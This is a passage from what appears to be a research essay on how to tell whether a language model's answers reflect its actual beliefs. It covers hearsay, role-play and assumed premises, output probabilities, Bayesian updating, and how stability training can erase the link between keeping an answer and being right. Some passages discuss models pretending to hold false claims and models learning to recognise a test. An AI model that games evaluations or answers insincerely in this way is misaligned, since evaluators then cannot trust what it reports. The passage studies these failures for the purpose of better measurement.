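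Caution about hearsay doesn't fully explain these results. Caution should shrink a response without reversing it, yet reversals became more common in all three models. OLMo also discounted hearsay only when it supported the statement. Its average rise after supporting sentences fell from 14.4 to 4.7 points, but its average drop after opposing ones stayed at about 26. To control for the source, researchers can keep it the same in every version of a prompt, or vary it deliberately and report its effect separately.

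How a researcher asks for the estimate can also make a model look firmer than it is. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them, movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen and from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo. But unchanged estimates became rarer and reversals more common. Much of the apparent firmness came from moves in opposite directions that cancelled out.

Role-play can also change a model's answers. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it then answered direct questions as if it believed the claim. When they also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, it often dropped the pretence. They also trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. Once they removed the instruction, the models no longer gave the false answers. In both cases, the answers changed a great deal while the underlying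 view apparently stayed the same.

Some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found may be role-play too. Their passage about Alice and Bob describes Bob as the weaker student, who needs only two correct answers out of four to pass. A model that continues the story with a wrong answer could be portraying Bob accurately. The child's request for help doesn't suggest that the answer should be wrong, so errors common to both passages are better evidence of a real failure.

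The same is true of a premise that a model accepts for the sake of argument. GPT-5.2, for example, offered to reason from "The Earth is flat" but declined to affirm it. To check for a role or an assumed premise, a researcher can ask the model, within the same conversation, to set it aside and give its own answer. Starting a new conversation is less informative because the weights haven't changed, so the original answer will return whether the model was pretending or had been persuaded. Asking within the same conversation can also mislead, because a model may keep up a role it learned in training or give whatever answer the request seems to invite.

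Output probabilities have all of these problems too. They depend on everything in the prompt, so a change in the question's meaning, an unreliable source or an instruction to pretend can lower the probability of "Fincher" without changing what the model would sincerely report.

### When an answer ought to change

Keeping an answer is a fault if the evidence against it is good enough. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 that Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, and a user shows it a page of credits naming Fincher. If the model is ten times as likely to see such a page when its answer is wrong as when it is right, the odds in favour of Tarantino fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 10, and the credence should fall to 0.29. A model that still names Tarantino holds its belief firmly but reasons badly. The models that kept an implanted falsehood while Claude pointed out its contradictions had the same fault,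 although keeping the falsehood counts as success in a test of robustness.

An output probability can reveal this fault only if it is measured again after the user shows the credits. If the probability of "Tarantino" fell only from 0.80 to 0.75, the model would have given the credits far too little weight.

This matters for training, because developers could reward a model for keeping its answers. Suppose that a model initially keeps 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when a user objects. If a kept answer scores 1 and a changed answer 0, the AUROC is

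(1 + 0.90 − 0.50)/2 = 0.70

After training, the model keeps 98% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones. It is more stable, so users will talk it out of fewer correct answers. But the AUROC has dropped to 0.52, so whether the model keeps an answer is now almost no help in predicting whether the answer is right. The stability score was informative because weakly supported answers tended to change more often, and training has removed most of that difference.

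Xu and colleagues' Structure-Aware Training carries this risk because it teaches a model to answer as though the preceding text weren't there. The training adjusts the model's output probabilities, so they could lose information too. The same thing can happen when stability isn't the goal. Instruction training raised the probability of the errors in Simhi and colleagues' tests. Althoubi also cites work by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers narrowed the range of reasoning a model explored.

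A developer can reduce the problem by training the model on cases where it should keep its answer and cases where new evidence should change it. The test should then use kinds of rewording and evidence absent from the training. If stability rises on the familiar kinds but not on the new ones, the model has probably learned to recognise the test.
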